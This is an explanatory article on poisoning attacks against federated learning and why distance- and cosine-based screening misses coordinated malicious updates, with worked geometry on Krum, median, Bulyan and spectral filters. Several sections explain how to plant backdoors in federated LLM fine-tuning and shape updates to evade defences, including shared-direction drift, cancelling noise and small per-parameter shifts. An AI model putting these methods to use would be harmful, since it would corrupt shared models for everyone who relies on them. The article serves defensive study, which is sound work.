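# Why distance and cosine-similarity screening can miss coordinated poisoning of federated learning

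## Federated training and the scores used to screen updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. According to *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple uses it to personalise Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to rate the credit of small firms.

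Federated training keeps clients' data private, but it also lets a dishonest client send any update it likes. In model poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the clients crafts updates that damage the shared model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Many defences give every update a score, usually its Euclidean distance from other updates or the cosine of the angle it makes with them, and drop the updates whose scores stand out. Malicious clients can sometimes pass this test by choosing their updates jointly, and researchers have been studying when this is possible since about 2018.

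### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters w, a list of numbers that can run to millions or billions. Each chosen client k runs ordinary gradient descent on its own nₖ examples, often for several passes, and returns its new parameters wₖ. The server then takes an average, weighted by how much data each client has:

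w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here n is the total number of examples held by the chosen clients. If Δₖ = wₖ − w is the update from client k, the same rule can be written as w_new = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ. Suppose two clients hold 100 and 300 examples and send changes of +0.4 and −0.2 for one parameter. The parameter moves by 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.2 = −0.05. The server then sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

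Averaging neural networks parameter by parameter does not obviously produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues tried it on pairs of small digit-recognition networks. The average did better than either network alone when both had started from the same parameters and trained on different data, but it did badly when they had started from different random parameters. Every round of federated averaging starts from a common model, as in the successful case.

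The formula does not limit how much one client can contribute, so a client that sends a large enough vector can move the average anywhere. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) cites earlier work in which a single bad client could ruin the shared model.

A company that trains on pooled records can search them for corrupt entries. A federated server never receives the clients' records, so it can neither search them nor rerun a client's training to check the result. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this is deliberate, because hiding the data is the reason for using federated learning. The defender has only the updates, a memory of past rounds, and perhaps a small dataset of the server's own. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that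 reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot score each client's update separately.

### What the attacker wants

Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats it as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses malicious updates that move the combined model as far as possible against the direction honest training would have taken it. "Byzantine" is a distributed computing term for participants that may send anything. If the attack works, an operator who tests the model can notice the higher error rate but can't tell from it which client was responsible.

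A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker, and then gives the attacker's output. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels cars of a certain colour as birds, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker picked. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a language model the trigger can be a phrase or a topic, and the planted behaviour can be a biased answer or compliance with a request that the model should refuse. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wants. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot measure this rate, and the usual accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

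Many authors count backdoors as a kind of targeted attack, but *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) uses "targeted" only for attacks that degrade the model on a particular subset of the data.

An attacker can pursue either aim through data poisoning, which means tampering with a client's training data and then training honestly on it. Crafting the update directly is much more powerful. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, which had 80,000 participants, 8 malicious clients that crafted their updates were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while data poisoning required 400.

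### Distance and cosine similarity

An update is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis per parameter. The Euclidean distance between two updates a and b is the straight-line gap between the tips of their arrows:

‖a − b‖ = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the arrows alone. With ‖a‖ for the length of a,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

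The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Some papers use cosine distance, which is 1 minus this value. For a toy model with two parameters, here is how four updates compare with a = (3, 4), an arrow of length 5:

| Update b | Euclidean distance from a | Cosine similarity with a |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 |
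| (−4, 3) | 7.07 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 10 | −1 |

The update (6, 8) is twice a, so its cosine similarity to a is 1, but its distance from a is more than three times that of (4, 3). Chen and colleagues prefer cosine similarity because it ignores length, which varies among honest clients with their amounts of data and learning rates. But a longer malicious update moves the average further, so several cosine-based defences also cap or rescale the lengths of updates.

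Either score needs something to compare the update with, and the choice matters as much as the formula.

One way to screen updates is to compare each with a reference vector. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme in which the server collects a small clean dataset of, say, 100 examples, trains on it, and weights each client by the cosine between the client's update and the server's. A server with no data can build a reference from what it receives. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method that takes the median of the received models and keeps those with the smallest cosine distance to it.

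Comparing updates with the average takes little computation and needs no data either, but the malicious updates are part of the average. Suppose nine clients send (0, 1) and one malicious client sends (100, 0). The average is (10, 0.9). Its cosine with the malicious update is 0.996, and its cosine with each of the other nine is 0.09, so the malicious update appears the most typical. The method of Muñoz-González and colleagues accounts for this. It computes the cosine between each client's parameters and the weighted average, then checks whether the mean of these scores is above or below their median. A mean below the median suggests a tail of low scores, so the server drops clients that score too far below the median; otherwise, it drops clients that score too high. It then recomputes the average and repeats until there are no more clients to drop. The method relies on an honest majority,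 because otherwise the median could be a malicious client's score.

The server can also compare clients with one another and record the scores in a pairwise similarity matrix. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, from 45 pairs for ten clients to 499,500 for a thousand. Krum, an early defence, uses distances of this kind to pick the update closest to its nearest neighbours. FoolsGold, by contrast, treats high similarity as suspicious and uses cosines to reduce the weight of clients that resemble each other too much.

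### Why honest updates differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example comes from the same source independently of the rest. Clients' data are rarely IID. One person's phone holds that person's vocabulary and photographs, and McMahan and colleagues define the federated setting partly by the fact that no single user's data represent the whole population. Training on such non-IID data makes honest clients' updates diverge.

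To study the effect, experimenters divide an ordinary labelled dataset unevenly among clients. They usually draw each client's mix of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions that sum to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) explores this method in detail. A single parameter, α, controls how much the mixes differ. A very large α gives every client the same mix, and as α approaches zero each client ends up with examples of only one class.

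Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. Plain federated averaging lost accuracy as α fell and the split became more skewed, dropping to 30.1% in the most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for training on pooled data. Adding momentum to the server's averaging step, so that each change carries over some of the previous ones, raised the 30.1% to 76.9%. These experiments included no attacker, so the loss of accuracy came from differences between clients.

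Papers define α differently. Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes, so that with ten equally common classes each gets α/10, whereas *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full α. A value of 0.5 in the second convention therefore corresponds to 5 in the first. With ten classes and IID data, two examples drawn at random from one client share a class 10% of the time. At α = 0.5, they share a class 25% of the time on average under the per-class convention and 70% under that of Hsu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also test at 0.5 and Chen and colleagues at 0.9, but comparing such settings requires checking which convention each paper uses.

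Skewed data make it hard for a server to choose a threshold for screening updates, because a strict threshold rejects honest clients whose data are unusual, while a lenient one leaves an attacker more room. Ten of the 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues catalogue assume IID data.

### Small updates for large language models

Few clients could train all the parameters of a large language model or send them back each round. Even LLaMA2-7B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has about 6.7 billion. Most federated work on language models therefore uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) devised for fine-tuning in general.

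LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the model computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, the client trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tuned model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

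In federated fine-tuning, clients typically send only A and B. In Chen and colleagues' setup, clients train 16,777,216 parameters on LLaMA2-7B, about 0.25% of the model. Other schemes send less. In *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026), clients train corrections to two kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers but share the corrections to only one kind, which reduces communication by a factor of up to 7.8 compared with existing methods.

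A server that screens LoRA updates still has to handle vectors with millions of coordinates. Clients can also send different numbers that represent the same change in the weights. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product BA, and hence the model's behaviour, unchanged. A distance or cosine computed on A and B therefore may not agree with one computed on the change in the weights.

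### The outlier assumption

Most screening relies on the assumption that malicious updates look different from benign ones. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) state in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* that defences based on distance or cosine similarity presuppose that a malicious update is statistically distinguishable, for instance because it is abnormally long or points in a different direction from the rest.

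Screening by distance or cosine similarity assumes that honest updates form a recognisable group and that malicious updates fall outside it. Either assumption can fail independently. Non-IID data make honest updates less likely to form such a group, and an attacker who knows or guesses the score can look for the most harmful update that still passes, which is called an adaptive attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this in 2018 by training their backdoored model with a penalty for looking anomalous, and it evaded detectors that measured cosine similarity to the shared model. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists several later attacks built to pass common defences, but still uses cosine similarity to separate consistent updates from outliers.

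Chen and colleagues think that for language models the assumption that malicious updates are the outliers is nearly the opposite of the truth. The malicious clients in their work all train towards the same backdoor, and their updates are very similar to each other, while honest clients with different data produce scattered updates. Where that holds, a server that discards the updates furthest from their neighbours will tend to discard those from honest clients.

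## Ten updates that score alike: what distance and cosine leave out

The following example is constructed, and its numbers follow from geometry alone. Ten clients send updates in one round. Seven are benign and three are malicious. The server screens the updates against a reference g, a vector of length 1 that stands for the direction honest training should take. Client i sends

xᵢ = g + uᵢ

where uᵢ is the client's deviation, which also has length 1 and lies at right angles to g. The seven benign deviations are at right angles to one another, as if each client's data pulled the model towards something different. The three malicious clients all use the same deviation v, which is at right angles to the benign ones.

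Every update lies at distance ‖uᵢ‖ = 1 from g and has length √2, so its cosine with g is 1/√2 = 0.707. A server that screens by either score, or by both, must either accept or reject all ten updates.

Without a reference, the server does worse. If it compares each update with the average of all ten, the malicious updates have a cosine similarity of 0.854 and the benign ones 0.722, because the three malicious updates are identical and pull the average towards themselves. Krum would pick a malicious update because each one has two identical neighbours.

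Real updates partly resemble those in the example. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, trained a next-word predictor on Stack Overflow posts and found that benign clients' updates were, on average, almost at right angles to one another. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) reports nearly identical directions when clients had IID data and lower similarity when they did not. Two benign updates in the example have a cosine of 0.5, which falls between these cases. *XFED* (2026) describes earlier coordinated attacks in which one malicious client computes an update and shares it with the others, so they all send the same or nearly the same vector.

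### What averaging does to the deviations

With equal weights, the average of the ten updates is

g + 0.3v + 0.1(u₁ + … + u₇)

The benign part has length 0.1 × √7 = 0.265, almost as long as the malicious part. But it is made up of steps of 0.1 in seven unrelated directions, while the malicious clients move the model by 0.3 in one direction they chose.

Adding clients shrinks the benign part but does not change the malicious part. With 1,000 clients, 300 of them malicious, the drift along v is still 0.3, but the benign deviations add up to only 0.026. Charles and colleagues observed the same shrinkage in training without attackers, where the length of the average update fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of clients.

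The example also assumes a generous amount of similarity between honest clients. If the cosine between two honest updates were 0.05 instead of 0.5, with deviations still of length 1, their shared part would have length 0.23. Three malicious clients would then move the model further along v than all ten clients together would move it along g.

The gap widens over many rounds. Suppose the malicious clients use the same v every round, while benign deviations point in new directions each time, as they would if they came from the random choice of training examples. After 100 rounds, the model has moved 30 along v, while the benign deviations have combined to 0.265 × √100 = 2.65.

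Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no aggregation rule without memory can fully prevent this. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which some error remains however long training runs. The error grows with the share of malicious clients and with the variance of honest gradients, which hides the attack in any single round. They propose keeping a running average of each client's updates. In the example, averaging equally over 25 rounds shrinks a benign client's deviation to length 1/√25 = 0.2 but leaves a malicious client's at length 1, so plain distance screening would catch the malicious clients.

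Averaging over time works only if the same clients return every round under the same identity and honest clients' deviations do not repeat. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all clients draw their data from one distribution. A hospital that treats mostly children would deviate in much the same way every round, and averaging would not remove that deviation.

### The pairwise similarity matrix

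In the pairwise similarity matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the cosine between xᵢ and xⱼ. For each of the 45 pairs in the example it is

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = (1 + uᵢ·uⱼ) / 2

where uᵢ·uⱼ is the inner product of the two deviations, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is 1 for identical deviations and 0 for deviations at right angles.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Cosine | Distance |
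|---|---|---|---|
| Two benign clients | 21 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| One benign, one malicious | 21 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Two malicious clients | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the 45 entries reveal the attack. No score against g contains this information, because each score depends on only one update.

### Trading agreement for drift

Attackers who expect the server to look for matching updates can make theirs match less. Suppose each malicious client keeps a component of length a along v, where a is between 0 and 1, and fills the rest of its deviation with a private direction pᵢ at right angles to everything else:

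uᵢ = a v + √(1 − a²) pᵢ

The deviation still has length 1, so the scores against g do not change. Two malicious deviations now have an inner product of a², because v is the only direction they share. The average moves 0.3a along v.

So the extra similarity between malicious updates falls with the square of a, while drift falls only in proportion to a. At a = 0.5, the attackers keep half their drift, 0.15, but a malicious pair's cosine is 0.625, which exceeds a benign pair's by only 0.125, down from 0.5. A defence that flags only very similar pairs would miss them. FedGraph, for instance, joins two clients only when their cosine exceeds 0.8, and the malicious pairs here reach that level only when a is at least about 0.77.

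*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, an early defence that checks for agreement between updates. The paper already considers malicious clients that add noise designed to cancel in the sum, which makes their updates look less alike without changing their combined effect on the model.

### Pooling weak evidence

A single cosine of 0.625 is weak evidence of coordination, because real benign pairs do not all have a cosine of exactly 0.5. Three such cosines among the same three clients are stronger evidence, and the server can combine them without knowing in advance which clients are working together.

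To do this, it puts the inner products uᵢ·uⱼ into a ten-by-ten matrix. It then looks for weights w₁, …, w₁₀, with squares that sum to 1, that make the combination w₁u₁ + … + w₁₀u₁₀ as long as possible. The greatest squared length that any weights can reach is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. If all ten clients are honest and their deviations are at right angles, every choice of weights gives 1. With a = 0.5, putting a weight of 1/√3 on each malicious client gives

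(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.25) / 3 = 1.5

The 3 counts each malicious deviation's inner product with itself, and the 6 counts the ordered pairs. The winning weights also point to the clients responsible. For k malicious clients the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)a², so the evidence grows with the size of the group even when each pair looks almost ordinary:

| a | Cosine of a malicious pair | Drift along v | Largest eigenvalue, 3 of 10 malicious | Largest eigenvalue, 300 of 1,000 malicious |
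|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 75.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 1.08 | 12.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 3.99 |

In the last row, a malicious pair's cosine differs from a benign pair's by 0.005, which is too small to detect in practice, but with 300 malicious clients the largest eigenvalue is still four times its honest value. A real server would have to estimate g before computing the deviations, and honest deviations would not be exactly at right angles, so the honest value would be somewhat above 1.

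The method comes from robust statistics. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that in high dimensions, outliers can shift an average substantially even though no one can identify them individually. Its standard case is a round cloud of points in d dimensions with variance 1 along each axis. A typical point lies about √d from the centre, so an outlier at that distance looks ordinary. Outliers in random directions mostly cancel out. To move the average far, they have to lie in the same direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy", and this alignment raises the variance in that direction.

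They also calculate the minimum variance that malicious points must add to move the average. If a share ε of the points moves the average by δ, those points must lie δ/ε out along that direction on average, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. In the ten-client example, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.3a, so the minimum is 0.3a², or 0.075 at a = 0.5. The server can find more than this minimum by measuring variance in a direction that also includes the private parts of the malicious deviations. In that direction, the variance about g is 0.15, a tenth of the eigenvalue, compared with 0.1 if all ten clients were honest.

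Diakonikolas and Kane prove that when the largest eigenvalue is close to its honest value, the average is close to the truth. For well-behaved data, the proof requires on the order of d/ε² samples. Chen and colleagues' language-model clients train 16.8 million parameters each, so at ε = 0.3, ignoring constants, the server would need about 190 million clients in a round. With ten clients, the guarantee does not apply, though the eigenvalue can still be a useful clue.

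Earlier filters with strong guarantees were slow, with running times that grew at least with the square of the number of parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* presents RandEigen, which uses a fast randomised method to find the direction in which the updates vary most, then removes updates that lie far out along it. Its running time is roughly proportional to the size of the input. In experiments, RandEigen countered ten poisoning attacks and remained effective with 20% of the updates corrupted, although the proof covers only corrupted shares below one twelfth.

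### Higher-order correlation

Papers on graph-based poisoning often say that an attack exploits or imitates "higher-order correlations". Here the term means a pattern in the joint arrangement of many updates or parameters that no single client's score shows. The three malicious clients at a = 0.5 form such a pattern. Statisticians often use similar words more narrowly, for a dependence among three or more variables that pairwise correlations do not capture.

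A similarity graph joins clients whose updates are similar. The server computes each edge from an entry of the pairwise matrix, so the graph adds no information, and if the server applies a threshold, some is lost. The graph helps because the server can read the edges together and check whether several clients are all joined to one another, whether a group is cut off from the rest, or whether one client connects two otherwise separate groups.

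Two rounds with the same matrix therefore have the same graph and clusters, and every test that uses only the matrix gives the same result for both. The matrix also omits the absolute directions of the updates, since rotating all ten together changes none of the cosines. So it can show that three clients agree on v, but not whether moving along v is harmful. A parameter graph, which joins model parameters that vary together across clients, does change under such a rotation and may hold information that the client matrix lacks.

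### Attacks that shift the pattern and attacks that keep it

Cai and colleagues build malicious updates with a graph-based generative model. They write that these updates maintain higher-order correlations with benign ones, but also that the last step of the construction embeds new correlation patterns. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different patterns.

A server may be able to detect an attack that changes a pattern by testing for that pattern. Cai and colleagues themselves suggest looking for a clique of malicious clients, all joined to one another and only loosely tied to the benign cluster. But even a sophisticated test fails if the attack preserves every pattern the test measures. An attack that passes distance and cosine screening may or may not change a pattern that a joint test measures, so someone has to run the joint test to find out.

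An attack that preserves the whole matrix can still do damage, though less. If the three malicious deviations are at right angles to one another, just like the benign ones, the matrix is exactly that of ten honest clients. But the sum of the three deviations has length √3, and the attackers can choose them so that it points along v. The average then moves 0.1 × √3 = 0.173 along v, 58% as far as with three identical updates. This is a case of the cancelling noise considered in 2018, because each deviation has a component of 0.577 along v and the remaining parts add up to zero.

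In a large round, attackers lose much more of their influence by hiding this way. If 300 of 1,000 clients keep their deviations at right angles to one another, they move the model by √300/1,000 = 0.017, compared with 0.3 if they send identical updates. So a joint test can limit the damage per round even when it identifies no one. But attackers who repeat the same v every round can accumulate small steps for as long as training lasts. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* acknowledges this gap and leaves open whether some attacks can succeed while biasing each step only a little.

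In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a server that learns from past rounds which directions the model usually moves in and filters out updates that stray too far outside them. They used CIFAR-10 with a very skewed split, ten clients per round and, in the main comparison, two attackers. In one attack, the malicious clients trained normally on wrong labels. Their updates stayed largely within the usual directions, so the filter had little to detect. Accuracy averaged over training was 39.0% with this filter and 57.1% with the geometric median, a simpler rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Without any attacker, the figures were 44.5% and 57.8%, so most of the gap was not due to the attack.

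Against an attack that steered the model while imperfectly imitating the usual directions, the order reversed, with SpectralKrum scoring 49.7% and the geometric median 39.6%. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that their kind of filter gives an advantage only when malicious updates leave the space of honest ones. The evidence is modest. It comes from one dataset and a network of about 10,000 parameters, and a defence scored higher under the steering attack than with no attacker, so differences of a few points mean little.

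### When honest clients agree

Non-IID data can make benign deviations agree without an attack. So far they have had nothing in common, which makes any agreement suspicious. Suppose four of the seven benign clients write in the same dialect, so that any two of their deviations have an inner product of 0.3. Their pairwise cosine is 0.65, higher than the 0.625 of the malicious pairs at a = 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is now 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, and the weights that reach it fall on the four dialect clients. A server that removed the group whose deviations agree most would remove these honest clients and keep the attackers.

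Some federated systems look for such groups. *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) uses the pairwise cosine matrix to find clients that need different models. In one example, users rate faces for attractiveness, and half like glasses while half don't, so no single model can suit everyone. When training settles, the weighted gradients of the two groups sum to zero. If neither gradient is zero, they must point in opposite directions, so with enough data per client the cosine is close to 1 within a group and close to −1 between groups. The server then splits the clients and trains a model for each group. The paper lists malicious clients as a special case of the same divergence.

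Newer work relies on the same connection between similar data and similar updates. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026) groups connected devices by the distance or cosine between their trained parameters, because clients with similar data tend to end up with similar parameters. In *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (2026), the clients are targets of cyberattacks, and the server clusters their gradients to find those facing the same campaign.

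*STAR-FL* (2026) describes a backdoor defence that instead treats similarity as a sign of attack. The server compresses the last-layer updates to two dimensions, clusters them, and labels the cluster with the higher average cosine malicious. If clustering separated the dialect speakers from the attackers in the example, this rule would label the dialect speakers malicious. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) warns that FoolsGold may also flag honest participants whose gradient histories are alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* found such false positives when the comparison used only a small share of the model's features, because honest clients then appeared to collude too.

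Skewed data also weaken scores computed one client at a time. In a highly non-IID test in *Coward* (2025), a malicious client's updates were slightly shorter than those of most benign clients. The clients that stood out were benign ones with large, very skewed datasets.

More computation on the same updates cannot fully resolve this. If three hospitals with the same specialism happened to send g + v, their updates would be identical to the attackers', and any rule that uses only the ten vectors would have to treat both groups the same way. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) applies this argument to a single unusual client, which may be an attacker or a valuable source of specialised data, and derives a lower bound on the error. The bound holds regardless of how many gradients the clients compute or how long training runs.

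A defence therefore has to assume some limit on how much honest clients differ. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives an upper bound of 1/(B² + 2) on the share of malicious clients that any method can tolerate, where B measures how widely honest gradients spread relative to the length of their average. The bound is a half when B = 0, a third when B = 1 and a sixth when B = 2.

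## Krum and the attack that hides inside the variance of honest updates

Krum, introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), was the first aggregation rule proven to tolerate malicious clients. The paper also proves that no sum of client updates with fixed weights tolerates even one malicious client.

A server could pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two malicious clients can defeat this rule together. One sends a vector far enough away to shift the average of all the updates. The other sends a vector at the shifted average, where the total is smallest. Krum prevents this attack by leaving distant updates out of the total.

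### How Krum picks an update

The server first fixes f, the number of malicious clients it wants to tolerate among n, and computes the squared distance between every two updates. For each update it then adds up the squared distances to the nearest n − f − 2 others:

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ

The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round, and the server discards the rest.

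In the ten-update example, with f = 3, each score sums the squared distances to the five nearest updates. A benign update lies at squared distance 2 from every other update, so it scores 10. If the three attackers send the same vector, each has two neighbours at distance 0 and three at squared distance 2, so it scores 6. If they share only a component a = 0.5 of their deviations, any two malicious updates lie at squared distance 1.5 and each scores 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 2 = 9, so Krum picks an attacker in both cases.

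For any a, the malicious score is 10 − 4a², so in this idealised case the slightest agreement is enough for Krum to select a malicious update. Real benign scores vary, which would often erase a very small advantage. But when Krum selects a malicious update, it gives that update full weight. The three identical updates then move Krum's output by 1 along their shared direction v, compared with 0.3 for a plain average.

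### What the proof covers

Blanchard and colleagues require 2f + 2 < n, which allows three malicious clients out of ten. They also require honest updates to be accurate:

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here g is the true gradient, d is the number of parameters, and √d · σ is the typical length of an honest client's deviation from g. The factor η grows with the number of clients and attackers:

η(n, f) = √( 2 ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

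With ten clients and three attackers, η is 9.1, so the theorem applies only if honest deviations are shorter than about a ninth of the gradient. In the example they are as long as the gradient, so the theorem does not apply. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, η is 36.

Clients can reduce the noise by computing each update from more training examples. Using b times as many divides the deviation by √b, and the clients in the example would need more than 83 times as many. Even that would help only if the deviations came from random sampling, and the proof assumes that all honest clients draw from one distribution.

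When both conditions hold, Krum's output points on average within 90 degrees of the true gradient, so training makes progress. This guarantee holds even if Krum sometimes selects a malicious update. Such an update can do only limited damage because, to be selected, it must score no worse than every honest update, which ties its position to the distances between honest updates.

The accuracy condition also tends to fail late in training, because the gradient shrinks near a good solution but the noise may not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat". They write that malicious clients can use the noise in this region to bias the server's choice.

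### Multi-Krum, median, trimmed mean and Bulyan

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest, wasting the other clients' work. Multi-Krum averages m updates instead. In one version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside and repeats until it has m updates. In a faster version, it computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues did not prove that the faster version is robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof nine years later, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. By then, practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum.

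Bareilles and colleagues measure robustness by the worst possible squared distance between the output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. A smaller number is better. For ten clients with three attackers, their formulas place this number between 3 and 7.8 for Multi-Krum with m = 7, and between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum. In the ten-update example, the upper bound for Multi-Krum allows an output 2.6 away from an honest average of length 1.07. That is far enough to permit a step backwards, so the proof guarantees finite damage but does not ensure that it is small.

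*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to Krum's scoring step that raises the number of attackers Krum can tolerate from fewer than (n − 2)/2 to fewer than n/2, the maximum for any rule.

Other rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for a parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean drops the few largest and few smallest values, usually as many at each end as there are suspected attackers, and averages the rest.

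Bulyan combines the two approaches to fix a weakness in Krum. In a model with a million parameters, the distance between honest updates is so large that a huge change to one parameter barely affects it. If every parameter has the same standard deviation, a change of 300 standard deviations in a single one lengthens the distance between two updates by about 2%. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then averages the selected values closest to the median. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so with ten clients it tolerates one attacker.

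The other rules can all be applied to the ten updates. For the median and the trimmed mean, the result depends on how the deviations line up with the parameters. If each deviation changes a parameter of its own, both rules remove the attack completely. Suppose instead that each deviation spreads evenly over a great many parameters, with a random sign for each. The deviations are then still almost at right angles, and three identical malicious updates have this effect:

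| Rule | Movement along v |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.30 |
| Multi-Krum, seven lowest scores | 0.43 |
| Trimmed mean, three values dropped at each end | 0.60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.71 |
| Krum | 1.00 |

Every robust rule does worse than the plain average here. Multi-Krum keeps all three attackers and drops three honest clients. For a typical parameter, about half of the seven honest values have the same sign as the attackers' value, and together with the three attackers they form a majority that determines the sign of the median.

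### A Little Is Enough

Defences of this period assumed that an attacker has to make a large change to at least one parameter. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters work better. The malicious clients all send the same vector, which differs from the honest mean in every parameter by a small multiple z of that parameter's standard deviation across honest updates. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation by training honestly on their own data, without seeing anyone else's update.

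The attack defeats the median because some honest updates always lie further from the honest mean than the attackers' value, on the same side. If these updates and the attackers' make up a majority, the median is at least as far out as the attackers' value.

The attack defeats Krum because small shifts add up in high dimensions. In a model with a million parameters, each with a standard deviation of 0.001 across honest clients, a typical honest update lies √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1 from the mean. A malicious update that shifts every parameter from the mean by half a standard deviation, or 0.0005, lies only 0.5 away. Its squared distance to a typical honest update is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, compared with 2 between two honest updates. The malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, and it also has identical copies at distance 0.

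But a shift of length 0.5 can do a lot of harm. Late in training, the true gradient might have length 0.2, so a server that accepted the malicious update would move the model mainly in the direction the attackers wanted.

The same geometry can help the server detect the attack. In a million dimensions, with independent noise in each, almost every honest update lies at a distance very close to 1 from the mean, so an update at 0.5 is suspiciously close to it. A test that flags only distant updates misses this, but the attack's updates were too close to the average in measurements from 2025 and 2026. At z = 1, malicious updates are about as far from the mean as honest ones, so the server can't use this distance to tell them apart.

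Baruch and colleagues first checked how large a shift has to be to do damage. They trained two small image classifiers, for the handwritten digits of MNIST and for CIFAR-10, and shifted the parameters of every client with no defence in place:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
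| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

They suggest that the attack does more damage on CIFAR-10 because the task is harder. Clients' updates differ more in direction, and the larger standard deviation lets attackers shift their own updates further without standing out.

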